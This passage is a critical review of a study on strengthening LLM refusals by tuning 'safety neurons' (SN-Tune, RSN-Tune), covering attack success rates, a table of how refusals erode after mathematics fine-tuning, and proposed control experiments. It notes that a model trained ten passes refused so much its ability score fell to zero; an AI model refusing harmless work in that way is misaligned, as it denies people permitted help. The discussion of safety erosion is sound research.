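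A low attack success rate (ASR) can also come from a model that refuses too much. Training a base model for 10 passes brought its ASR to zero, but its general ability score also fell to zero, which didn't happen with one pass. The ability score is based on knowledge and mathematics questions, which don't sound harmful, so it can't show whether the model now refuses harmless requests that sound harmful.

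These results also don't show that the choice of neurons matters. Zhao and colleagues compare SN-Tune with Circuit Breakers, another safety training method, which lowered Llama 3's average ASR to 3.0 percent. They don't compare SN-Tune with training an equal number of random neurons on the same 50 refusals, which might work almost as well.

The stronger refusals didn't last through later fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained two models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with and without preparation. The preparation in RSN-Tune leaves out the foundation neurons, which are also active for Wikipedia text. All parameters could change during the mathematics training.

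| Model | ASR of the original model | After mathematics, no preparation | After mathematics, SN-Tune first | After mathematics, RSN-Tune first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 41 | 38 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36 | 79 | 72 | 41 |

SN-Tune had lowered Mistral's ASR on direct requests to zero, but the mathematics training raised it to 72 percent, undoing almost all the benefit of the extra safety training. RSN-Tune did much better, and neither method lowered mathematics scores by more than 2 points. But even with RSN-Tune, Llama 2, which originally complied with none of the requests, complied with about a quarter of them after the mathematics training.

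Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap with the foundation neurons. On their account, mathematics training changes these neurons, so refusals stored there are lost, while those stored elsewhere are safer. Measuring how much each group of neurons changed during the mathematics training would test this. The bypass hypothesis could also explain why the protection was only partial, because the selected neurons could stay much the same while the rest of the model learned to work without them. Freezing the selected neurons during the mathematics training would help distinguish the two explanations. If the ASR still rose to 26 percent in Llama 2, changes to those neurons couldn't be the cause.
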